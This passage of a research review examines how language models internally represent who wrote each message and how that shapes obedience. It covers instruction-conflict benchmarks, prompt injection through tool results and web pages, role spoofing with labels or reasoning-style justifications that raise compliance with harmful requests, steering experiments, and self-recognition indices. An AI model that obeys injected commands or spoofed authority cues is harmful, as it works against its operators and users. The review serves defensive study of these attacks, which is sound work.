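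Other models favour later text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate the effects of position, role and written label. A standard test that sets a system message against a user message changes all three at once. WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each a task with up to five conflicting instructions, such as five different ways to capitalise the names of data fields. The wording of the instructions stays the same, and only the way they reach the model changes. Laddha and colleagues collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models in three families, running the Qwen models with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations. A program determined which instruction each reply followed.

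The table gives the range across each family's configurations. The percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. "Operator's line" is an instruction in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) that conflicts with a later instruction.

| Family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Operator's line wins against a later line |
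|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72.4–90.3% | 25.0–48.5% | 6.1–17.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79.6–94.7% | 23.0–62.7% | 11.7–41.5% |
| gpt-oss | 75.1–76.3% | 53.2–53.4% | 62.9–75.7% |

When two conflicting lines appear in a single message, every model usually follows the first. When each line has its own message, the models follow the first line less often, by 20 to 61 percentage points, and Qwen 3 usually follows the second. Both lines carry the user tag in this comparison, so the models are responding to the boundary between messages, not to a change of role. When the operator's line conflicts with another, the Qwen models often follow the other line, partly because the operator's comes first. Only gpt-oss follows the operator's line in most of these conflicts.

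WhoWins measures which instruction a model obeys, not whom it takes to be the author. In Qwen 3, the advantage of the later line was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task than when the later line came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it, and people often change their minds mid-conversation. This suggests that Qwen 3 models may override the system message without mistaking its source. The replies rarely show whether this is the case, because at most 2.9% of those that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

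### Written labels

Anyone can add a label such as "Reference:" or "Operator policy" to a message, because labels are ordinary text. Kawada and Kellis therefore distinguish claimed from authenticated provenance. Labels can still have a large effect. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. They varied only the label in front of the statement. GPT-5.5 gave that wrong answer 95.6% of the time with the label "Instruction:", 80.2% with "Reference:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% with "Example:". Without the statement, it answered 85.4% of the questions correctly.

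The effect depends on more than a single keyword. When Zhu and colleagues put the "Reference:" statement inside an "Example:" frame, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 28.2% of the time, much less often than with "Reference:" alone. The label's meaning doesn't fully explain the effect either, since the made-up word "Zorple:" misled Llama-3-8B more often than any other label, 88.4% of the time. On arithmetic problems, where the models had to derive the answer themselves, they almost never adopted the wrong one.

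These labels mostly affect whether the model treats a statement as a serious claim. The label "Example:" suggests that nobody is asserting the answer, but it doesn't indicate who wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that a few words can change how a model uses a passage, but it does not test whether they change who the model thinks wrote it.

WhoWins directly compares a written label with a real role. Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line, headed by words such as "Operator policy for this deployment", in either the real system message or a user message, with identical text. Contrary to what one would expect, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's line less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message, provided it came before the conflicting instruction. This held in all 26 configurations, with differences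 of 6.4 to 48.8 percentage points.

Laddha and colleagues point out a confound in this comparison. The chat templates also put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the real policy is next to these definitions, while the labelled copy comes after them. No configuration showed a clear drop in output-format tasks, which offer no tools of their own. But the tool definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ordering and refusal tasks also come with tools, and there the real role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points.

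In gpt-oss, the role clearly has an effect that the label cannot reproduce. When the operator's line came last, the model followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a real developer message, but in only 54% to 63% if it was labelled user text. Even where the labelled copy does better, the model may be following it as a request from the user rather than attributing it to the operator, because the copy carries the user tag.

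### Why training leaves several rules standing

Training on ordinary conversations does little to favour the correct rule over trusting imitated markers or guessing from style, as the two-layer proof suggested. The same goes for recognising the system message by its place at the start. Edelman and colleagues therefore see mistakes about roles as failures of out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on unusual ones.

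The rules give different answers only when cues conflict. Developers can add examples with conflicting cues to the training data, but each example rules out only the shortcuts that get it wrong. Wang and colleagues trained their model to stop judging by task type, then found that it judged by position. In the toy model, training against misleading content led it to rely on markers that anyone could imitate.

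This account explains why several rules survive training, but not which one a model will adopt. Wang and colleagues suggest it adopts the easiest one to learn. Usually a few marker tokens separate the system message from the user's, while the wording provides evidence throughout both. Pretraining data contains few conversations in chat format, so models are initially weak at noticing the markers, and they may already be very good at recognising the start of a text. Making the markers trainable barely helped, raising the model's success rate on one set of attacks from 33% to 35% and lowering it on another from 33% to 32%. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that would reach every token, and tried adding a gap in the position numbers between messages.

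If the main problem is that the training data lacks conflicts, adding a broad enough range of them might be sufficient. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome role spoofing this way, but doubt that adding cases guarantees a robust rule. Their Qwen experiment supports both views, since training carried over to unseen imitations of structure but not to misleading content. Each copy of the model was trained against only one of the two, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained against both would learn the correct rule or another shortcut.

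## Does the role representation change what the model does?

Ye and colleagues use the term *role confusion* for cases where a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one its tag gives. If an agent obeys a command in a web page because it internally mistakes the command for its user's, it should comply more often when the command's Userness is higher. Ye and colleagues tested this prediction in gpt-oss-20b, measuring the role scores before the model began its response.

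### Compliance rises with the role scores

In 1,000 trials, an agent read a tool result that contained a command it should have ignored. Ye and colleagues ranked the trials by the command's average Userness and divided them into groups. The agent complied in 2% of the trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. In another 626 trials, a user message combined a harmful request with a justification for answering it. Compliance rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

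The 626 trials are harder to interpret because they mix two kinds of text. Some justifications imitated the model's reasoning style and averaged 79% CoTness, while plain rewordings of them averaged 29%. Much of the rise may therefore come from comparing two styles that differ in many ways. Partial rewordings provide some of the values in between. Across six versions, the compliance rate was 61% at an average CoTness of 79%, 58% at 75%, 42% at both 65% and 60%, 26% at 42%, and 10% at 20%.

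For the agent trials, Ye and colleagues checked whether Userness predicts compliance beyond what the surrounding text openly claims about the command's source. They fitted a logistic regression for the probability p that the agent complies:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the text claims the user role) − 0.64 (if it claims the tool role).

Userness runs from 0 to 1. For text that claims the assistant role, which is the baseline, the formula gives a compliance rate of about 28% at a Userness of 0.2 and 70% at 0.5. The trials are not independent because they reuse 212 wordings, but the standard error of the Userness coefficient (1.30) accounts for this. Userness therefore predicts compliance even among texts that claim the same role.

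### Wording as an instrument

The correlation can't show whether the perceived role causes compliance or merely accompanies something else that does. The direct test is to change the perceived role inside the model without changing the text, but Ye and colleagues had no reliable way to do this. In an online discussion, Charles Ye (charlescye) defended the causal claim using *instrumental variables*, a method from economics.

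Suppose researchers want to know whether exercise improves health but can't make anyone exercise. They can invite a random half of their subjects to a free gym. If the invited half becomes healthier, and an invitation can affect health only by getting people to exercise, then exercise must be responsible. In the agent trials, the wording around the command takes the place of the invitation:

wording → perceived role → compliance.

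The command is identical in every trial and the team drew the wording at random, so differences between commands can't explain the result. Compliance can't have caused the Userness score either, because the score came first. A third factor could still have caused both. According to Ye, that factor would have to vary with real role tags when the text is the same, since the probe learned to detect this variation. It would also have to influence compliance and respond to wording that claims the user role. Ye argues that any realistic factor with all these properties is either the role itself or a component of it.

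The requirement about real tags is too strict. A rival factor doesn't need to affect the probe's score, because the wording could affect the score and compliance separately. For example, a phrase that attributes the command to the user might also make the command stand out from the rest of the page. The phrase would then raise both Userness and compliance, even if real tags had no effect on how much a command stands out. The gym study would have the same problem if the invitation came with free medical advice.

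The regression gives mixed evidence on whether the claimed role affects compliance separately from the role the agent perceives. Userness predicted compliance even among texts that claim the same role, which counts against the simplest alternative, that the agent responds only to the claim. But the claimed role also predicted compliance when Userness was held constant. This could be because the claim has a separate effect, or because Userness is an imperfect measure of the perceived role.

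Trust is an alternative explanation that could meet all of Ye's requirements. A user tag, or wording that claims the user role, may lead the model to trust a passage more, and that trust may make the model more likely to obey it. *TrustMI* (2026) describes a way to steer how much an assistant trusts its user. The method learns only from user messages, but using it to reduce trust in tool results made injected commands succeed less often in all six models tested, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. Reducing trust in the user's messages alone did not help. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 21.2%, perhaps because the model then relied more on the tool results.

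So an internal variable that applies to both users and tools can change whether an agent obeys a tool result. The experiment doesn't show that misleading wording works through this variable. Ye could also reply that trust is part of what a role is. The distinction between trust and authorship may not matter much for predicting an attack, but a model that correctly represents a command as coming from a web page and still treats it as trustworthy has not misidentified its source.

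A single variable for deference to any source seems less likely. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where models give a wrong answer because a cited source or the user suggested it. In three of four models, including GPT-OSS, removing an internal direction linked to the cited source reduced agreement with cited sources more than agreement with users. Removing the direction linked to the user reduced agreement with users more. These models therefore seem to have at least partly separate mechanisms for deferring to cited sources and to users.

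### Steering and patching the reasoning role

In 2026 Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, published an attempt to directly change a model's internal representation of role. Using gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, Mogford first reproduced the direction of the main results, though not their exact size. Mogford then asked whether what the probe reads drives the model's decision or only correlates with it.

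Mogford tested 16 harmful requests, each with a justification written in two versions, one in the model's reasoning style and one in plain wording. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but had little effect on compliance. Even when steering brought both versions to a CoTness of about 0.93, the model complied with 75% of the requests with reasoning-style justifications and 25% of those with plain ones. This seemed to show that the probe's direction could be used to measure the role representation but did not control compliance.

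But a null result from steering is informative only if the same procedure can change behaviour when it should. Mogford therefore added a positive control, using a vector from the average activations of refused attempts to those of successful ones. Steering the plain version towards compliance lowered the rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the reasoning-style version towards refusal lowered it from 75% to 62%. These are changes of one and two requests out of 16. They did not show that the procedure could change the model's decision at all, so Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

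*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a different signal. A probe could predict how firmly an agent was committed to its next action, but steering towards a chosen action produced it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. The experiment had no steering vector known to work as a positive control, so this failure does not show that the signal has no causal effect either.

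Mogford next used activation patching, copying activations from the plain version into the reasoning-style run at layers 8, 12 and 16. This lowered compliance from 75% to 25%. To test whether role was responsible, Mogford transferred only the part of the difference in activations that lay in the role probe's four-dimensional subspace. This part was too small to change behaviour unless it was amplified, and an equally amplified change in a random four-dimensional subspace then had about the same effect. A random change of the same size as the full patch also lowered compliance just as much as the patch did.

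Patching therefore failed a specificity control, because any sufficiently large disturbance could also stop the attack. The experiment does not rule out an effect of the role component, since damage this large would hide it.

Two other findings led Mogford to suspect that the probe's direction does not drive compliance. About 95% of the difference between activations on reasoning-style and plain text lay outside the probe's role subspace, and CoTness largely stopped predicting success once style was held fixed. The 95% figure is weak evidence, because activations on two differently worded texts differ in many ways unrelated to whether the model complies.

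Even a small component of an activation can affect what the model does. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) switched the output format of a small Gemma model with a change equal to 0.6% of the activation's length.

Ye accepts much of this in a reply to Mogford. Ye describes the probe's directions as downstream measurements of the model's role feature, not necessarily the vector that causes it, and says the team's early success with steering was not robust. Ye also concedes that the instrument argument is weaker for reasoning than for the agent trials. A plain rewording changes many things at once. CoTness also has to vary a lot before its relation to compliance becomes visible, which may be why it predicts so little within one style.

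### A vector that does move compliance

A team from the 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, studied the cleaner contrast between user and tool. Their agent, again gpt-oss-20b, had to summarise a web page that contained a command it should have ignored. The text before the command attributed it to the user in one version and to a tool in the other. The team averaged the activations of the command's own tokens at layer 11 in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average.

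Adding this vector to the command labelled as tool text raised compliance from nearly 0% to nearly 80% as the strength increased. Applying the reverse vector to the command labelled as user text lowered compliance to nearly 0%. A role probe at layer 14 moved in step with both changes. With 50 runs at each strength, the 80% rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, much less than the effect.

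This result avoids the main problem with Mogford's patching. Almost any damage can stop an attack, but damage is unlikely to make an agent carry out a multi-step command it would otherwise ignore. The result also strengthens the instrument argument, because the activations changed while the words stayed the same, so a direct effect of the wording can't explain the increase.

The vector may still contain more than role, such as trust, because it captures everything that the two attributions change in the command's activations. Steering can also change behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In the tasks examined in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), steering vectors changed behaviour, but replacing the activation with the exact one from a correct prompt had almost no effect. A steering vector scaled down to the size of the natural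 difference was similarly ineffective. Testing whether the vector still raises compliance when scaled to the natural difference between the two attributions would be a useful check on the CAMBRIA result.

### Why a probe's weights may not steer

A probe and a difference of means answer different questions. The probe looks for the direction that best separates two groups of activations, while the difference of means measures how far the average activation moves. If both groups are roughly normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best separating direction is

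w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_user − μ_tool),

where μ_user and μ_tool are the group averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours coordinates that vary little within each group, because they make the groups easier to tell apart.

Suppose changing the role from tool to user moves one coordinate by 1 and another by 4, and the coordinates' variances within each group are 0.1 and 10. The difference of means is (1, 4), but the probe's weights are proportional to (1/0.1, 4/10), or (1, 0.04). Steering along the weights would raise the probe's score sharply while barely moving the second coordinate. If later layers rely on that coordinate, the model's behaviour will hardly change. Something like this could explain how Mogford raised CoTness to 0.93 without making the model comply.

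A difference of means does not always work for steering, however. Galeone and colleagues compared questions about real entities with questions about invented ones, such as what the capital of a nonexistent country is. The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Another direction separated them almost perfectly too, though its cosine with the difference of means was only 0.11. Many directions can therefore detect the same property, and their accuracy does not show which of them affect the model's behavior.

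The examples used to compute the averages also matter. Mogford's failed positive control was also a difference of means, but it compared successful attempts with refused ones, which may have differed in subject and wording, whereas the CAMBRIA team compared activations for an identical command. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a vector learned from injected commands on many topics changed Qwen3-4B's outcome in 43.3% of cases, exactly as often as a random vector of the same length. A vector from a comparison that excluded differences of topic restored a strong effect.

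Nobody has yet found an equally clean comparison for reasoning. The CAMBRIA team's method captures the effect of a label, but the model recognises reasoning mainly by its style. Measuring the effect of style means comparing reasoning with a paraphrase, and the two texts would differ in many ways, which was also the problem in Mogford's experiment. The steering result therefore supports a causal role for the distinction between user and tool, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for imitated reasoning.

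### Readable early, effective late

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where it is made. Yu and colleagues studied this using their direction for telling instructions from data, which concerns how a passage should be used, not who wrote it. In one of their easier tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe separated the two perfectly by layer 4 of 28. They then tested at which layers a change along this direction would alter the model's choice of tool.

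They used 100 pairs of user requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. While the model processed the calculator request, they replaced part of its activation h with the corresponding part of h_D, the activation from the weather request. With d as the instruction–data direction, scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + d (d · (h_D − h)).

This changes only the activation's position along d. A second patch replaced everything except that position. The table shows how often each patch made the model choose the weather tool.

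| Layer | Only the position along d | Everything else | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% | 100% |

The distinction is thus readable many layers before a change along its direction affects the model's choice of tool. But the two requests have the same role, since both are instructions the model should follow, and they differ in the tool they need. If d represented only the difference between instructions and data, the two activations should have had similar positions along it, and swapping those positions should have had little effect. The high rates suggest that in the later layers d also carries information about which tool the model is about to call.

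That is plausible, because models represent the choice of tool in a simple form. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier work that switched an agent's choice of tool by adding the average difference between the activations for two tools. Yu and colleagues caution that their patches show that the model responds to an edit, but not how the unedited model uses the direction.

In their tests on attacks, the direction mattered less. On simple artificial tool results, steering against it lowered the success of injected commands from 46% to 26%. It had almost no effect on 240 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet injected commands while using tools: attack success was 34.6% without steering, 33.8% with it and 34.2% with a random direction. A second vector, computed from hijacked and non-hijacked AgentDojo runs, lowered attack success to 21.2%. Because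 this vector reflects how the runs ended, it could include anything that makes an agent follow an injected command, whether or not the agent mistakes the command's role.

### When the system message and the user disagree

The same difficulty affects the evidence on conflicts between the system message and the user. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. It obeyed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when the instruction was in the system message than when it came first in a user message containing both conflicting instructions. For Gemma-4-31B, putting the instruction in the system message raised obedience by 45 points. Moving an instruction between messages changes what these models do, but it changes the message boundary as well as the role.

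As with Llama-3.1-8B, probes predicted which side of an instruction conflict two other models would obey. Balanced accuracy was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for classifiers given only the instructions and their phrasing. These probes detect the outcome of the conflict, which a model could resolve without using any representation of who wrote each instruction.

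Ye and colleagues tested the link to role more directly, using 160 instruction conflicts in gpt-oss-20b. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.60 for the size of the activations. These comparisons do not account for some instructions being easier to override than others, a difference that explained much of the outcome in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' data.

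In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the average direction from four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the four individual directions reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may cancel what is particular to each conflict and keep what they share. The result also shows that probe weights can sometimes steer a model, despite the difficulties described above.

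In some conflicts, the improvement depended on which request the system message made. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, a structured data format, steering raised obedience to the system message to 85%. When the requests were swapped, obedience remained very low. The conflict over past and present tense showed the same one-sided pattern. In these two conflicts, the vector may push the model towards one kind of output, regardless of who asks for it. Steering worked in both arrangements for the choice between bulleted and numbered lists and for the opening word of the reply, so a fixed push towards one output can't explain the effect there.

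## How models mark their own messages

Most of the experiments so far concern how a model identifies whose instructions it is reading. A model also has to distinguish its own earlier messages from everyone else's. In "I have already emailed the hotel", "I" refers to Priya's assistant if the sentence is in one of the assistant's messages, and to Priya if it is in one of hers. Li and colleagues looked for an internal mark of this distinction in 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They used texts that give no hint of who wrote them, so only the role tag could produce such a mark.

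A *self-index* is a difference in a model's activations that distinguishes its own messages from those of every other role. *Self-recognition* is the model's ability to say correctly that a message was its own. In animals, one can exist without the other, since nearly all animals process their own signals differently from outside ones, but most species fail to recognise themselves in a mirror. In both terms, "self" has a purely functional meaning, the capacity to distinguish what belongs to one's own role from what comes from elsewhere. Li and colleagues leave subjective experience aside.

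### One text in three messages

The team wrote 150 short descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, such as a note about the entries in a ledger. None contains "I", "you", a role name or an instruction. They used the model's own chat template to make three versions of each text, as an assistant, user or system message. In the main experiment, this message opens the conversation and is followed by the same user message in all three versions. Because the researchers wrote every text, "the model's own message" here means the one tagged as the assistant's. They used 75 texts for fitting and the other 75, which shared no wording with the first set, for testing.

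At each layer, the three versions of a text produce three activations. Let D_AU be the distance between the assistant and user versions, and D_AS and D_US the distances for the other two pairs. The distance ratio of the assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2).

Suppose the user and system versions are close together, with D_US = 2, and the assistant version is farther from both, with D_AU = D_AS = 5. Then R_A = 2/5 = 0.4. For the user role, R_U = D_AS / ((D_AU + D_US) / 2) = 5/3.5 ≈ 1.43, and R_S has the same value.

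A layer carries the self-index if R_A is lower than both R_U and R_S for at least 60 of the 75 test texts (80%). Li and colleagues apply this rule both to the average activation over the text and to the activation at the last token before the model begins its answer, the *response onset*. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network meets the rule in either case.

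The rule measures how consistently the assistant version stands apart, not how far. R_A is the smallest ratio whenever D_US is the smallest distance, so distances of 4.8, 5 and 5 would pass as well, with R_A = 0.96. One of the three roles has to be the odd one out, and at any single layer it could be the assistant by chance, so a pass at only a few layers is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger for the models that recognise their own messages, since each carries the index at every layer in the last third of the network.

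### Thirteen models with an index, seven that recognise their messages

To test recognition, the team asked each model who wrote the message before the question. The options were "you", "the user" and "the system", in varying order. A model counts as recognising its own messages if it answers "you" for them at least 10 percentage points more often than it does for either user messages or system messages.

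Thirteen of the 25 models have a self-index, and seven of these recognise their own messages. None of the twelve models without an index does. The table shows the seven, followed by one model that has only the index and one that has neither. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, except for MiMo, which answered directly.

| Model | Layers with the index (text) | Layers with the index (response onset) | "You" for own messages | "You" for others, at most |
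|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 33 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 38 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 19 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% |
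| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 2% | 0% |

If the index and recognition were unrelated, the chance that all seven models with recognition would fall among the 13 with an index is

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004.

This calculation treats the seven models as independent, but two are gpt-oss models and two belong to the Qwen3.8 family, so it somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

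The models said to "recognise" their own messages also vary widely in how well they do so. EXAONE answers that it did not write most of its own messages, and it passes by only two percentage points. Its tag affects its answers, but they are too unreliable to depend on.

Moonlight-16B-A3B comes closest to being a counterexample. None of its layers carries the index, yet it gives "you" a higher probability for its own message than for the others in 136 of the 150 texts. The average difference is only 7 points (66% against 59%), so it does not count as recognition. Li and colleagues report that the pattern holds for any threshold of at least 8 points. A model can therefore be slightly sensitive to the assistant tag without having an index as they define it, though Moonlight does gain one if the 80% rule is relaxed to 70%.

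GLM-4.6V-Flash shows how a model can carry the index without recognising its messages. Without reasoning, it answers "you" 55% of the time for its own messages and 54% for others. Li and colleagues explain such cases by writing the activation as

h = c + u + ε for the model's own message, and h = c + ε for any other,

where c represents the content, u is the index and ε is everything else. A later computation that reads the activation along a direction w picks up the difference w · u. If w is nearly perpendicular to u, the result is the same whoever wrote the message. The mark is then decodable, but the computation that answers the question does not use it.

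Reasoning doesn't make up for a missing index. Eight of the models without one can write out their reasoning before they answer, but they still identify at most 8% of their own messages as theirs. General capability doesn't explain the differences between models either. Whether a model had the index and recognition was almost unrelated to its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions (rank correlation 0.07), and only moderately related to its total number of parameters (0.42).

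Real conversations rarely open with an assistant message, so the team also tested 17 models with a user's request before the message. Again, every model that recognised its own messages had an index. Google's Gemma-4-31B had no index and didn't recognise its messages in the main experiment, but here it recognised them and had an index at the response onset in 40 of its 60 layers. A model that lacks an index in one layout may therefore still mark its own messages in another.

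### Effects on the next token

The index also affects a model when nobody asks about authorship. While it reads a message, a model predicts each next token, and researchers can compare its predictions for the same text under two tags. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For a small difference δ between two last-layer activations, it is approximately

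KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. Doubling δ quadruples the divergence. If the output is no more or less sensitive to the index than to the difference between the user and system versions, changing a message from user to assistant should shift the predictions about 1/R_A² times as much as changing it from user to system. With R_A = 0.4, the factor is 6.25.

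Across the 25 models, the predicted and measured ratios had a rank correlation of 0.94. On a logarithmic scale, the measured ratio rose with 1/R_A at a slope of 1.57. The 95% interval, 1.25 to 2.13, includes the predicted slope of 2.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the difference between two versions of a message persists along its length. They took the part of the difference shared across texts and compared its size in the last third of the message with its size in the first third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and an outside one kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the two outside roles kept half.

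To judge the size of these effects, the team changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example from "hospital" to "school". In Qwen3.8-27B, the resulting difference shrank to 39% of its size over the course of the message. In models that recognise their own messages, changing the word shifted the predictions a median of 8% as much as changing the tag from user to assistant did. In models with neither the index nor recognition, the median was 81%.

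The same comparison shows whether any role tag has a large effect or only the assistant's. The table gives group medians.

| Measure | Neither | Index only | Index and recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in predictions: own role ÷ difference between outside roles | 0.46 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Shift in predictions: difference between outside roles ÷ ordinary word | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Extra share of the difference kept for the own role | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

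The effect of the assistant tag rises from left to right. The difference between user and system tags is larger than the difference an ordinary word makes in every group, but it shows no such trend.

All three measures describe the same difference between activations, so they are not independent confirmations. The predictions also show that the difference reaches the model's output.

### Swapping the index

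To test whether recognition depends on the index, Li and colleagues edited the activations of six models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions that best capture how a text's activations differ between the assistant and user versions. They then changed an activation x to

x′ = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ,

where y is the activation of the same text under the other tag and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit replaces x's positions along these directions with those of y and leaves the rest of x alone.

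*Removal* gives the model's own message the values of the user version, and *installation* does the reverse. The team made these edits at every layer, on the message, the tokens that close it and the user message after it, but not on the role header. The method avoids two weaknesses of the steering experiments described earlier, because both runs contain the same text and the new values come from a real run instead of an amplified vector.

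In the table, closing 100% of the gap means that the model answers "you" as often as it does for the other role.

| Model | "You" for own message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
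| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

After removal, every model claimed at most 7% of its own messages. Installation made models claim user messages to widely varying degrees. It had almost no effect in GLM-5.3-Flash, where even using 64 directions per layer closed only 21% of the gap.

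Swapping values along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points. The contrast is clearest in Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss. In MiMo and EXAONE, the gap was small to begin with, and removing 64 random directions closed 68% of it in MiMo and 55% in EXAONE, so their recognition seems easy to disturb in other ways too.

The edits did not damage the models' other abilities. After either edit, every model still correctly reported the last number in the message and multiplied two two-digit numbers at least 93% of the time. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, swapping the values between user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points, so a claim of authorship requires the values from the assistant version.

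By editing only some tokens or layers at a time, the team found that these four configurations read the index mostly from the message's closing tokens and within the first two thirds of the network. The index is still present in the last third, but editing it there has little effect, so a probe on those layers would detect an index that the model has already finished using.

### A game that never asks who wrote a message

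An edit that changes a model's answer to "who wrote this?" might not change anything else the model does. Li and colleagues therefore designed a number-guessing game in which the right move depends on who wrote which message. The setter thinks of a number and the guesser tries to find it. The setter must reply "Go ahead" if the guesser has not yet guessed, while the guesser replies with a number.

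The conversation contains the message "I'm the setter for this game." The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message has the assistant tag, because "I" then refers to the model, and should guess if it has the user tag.

Before running the game, the team decided to include a model only if it played differently under the two tags without edits and could answer a simple control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed because, under either of two system prompts, they acted as the setter in all or nearly all of the trial games, even when the user had made the announcement. They recognise their own messages to some extent when asked, but do not use authorship in this game.

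For the remaining models, the table shows how each edit changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter, in percentage points. Each cell gives the results for the two system prompts. gpt-oss-120b failed the control question under the first prompt.

| Model | Removal from own announcement | Installation in user's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
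| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – / −100 | – / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, and random edits changed the share by at most two points. The index therefore influences behaviour beyond the explicit question. But 5 of the 18 edits had no effect. In one of these cases, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning stopped claiming its own messages after removal but still played the setter in every game. It must have used something other than the edited values to determine its role, possibly the role header, which the edits left unchanged and later tokens can attend to directly.

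Li and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is a readout of the self-index. Their edits support this for the explicit question, but the game suggests that a model can also act on authorship through some other mechanism. Assigned authorship also affects more practical judgments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it is in an earlier assistant message than when it is in a user message.

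### How much of the index is formatting

Templates often mark an assistant message with more than the word "assistant". In Qwen3.8-27B, an empty reasoning block precedes the text of an earlier reply. In gpt-oss, a channel tag marks the text as a final reply. User and system messages have neither, so the index could be a response to these extra tokens.

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's self-index depends largely on the empty block. With the block omitted through a template option, the index remained at only 9 of the 64 layers on the text, all in the first fifth of the network, and at none at the response onset. By Li and colleagues' rule, the model then has no self-index. Its claim to its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the index survived at 51 layers on the text and 31 at the response onset, and the model still claimed 63% of its messages.

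In gpt-oss, the team instead prevented all later tokens from attending to the two added tokens. The claim rate fell from 77% to 61% in gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% in gpt-oss-120b, so these models rely much less on the extra formatting. Replacing the index values still removed the claims.

The added tokens also shift the position of every token after them. Giving these later tokens the positions they would have in a user message did not change Qwen3.8-27B's index at any layer, and the claim rate stayed at 79%, so the shift in position is not the reason.

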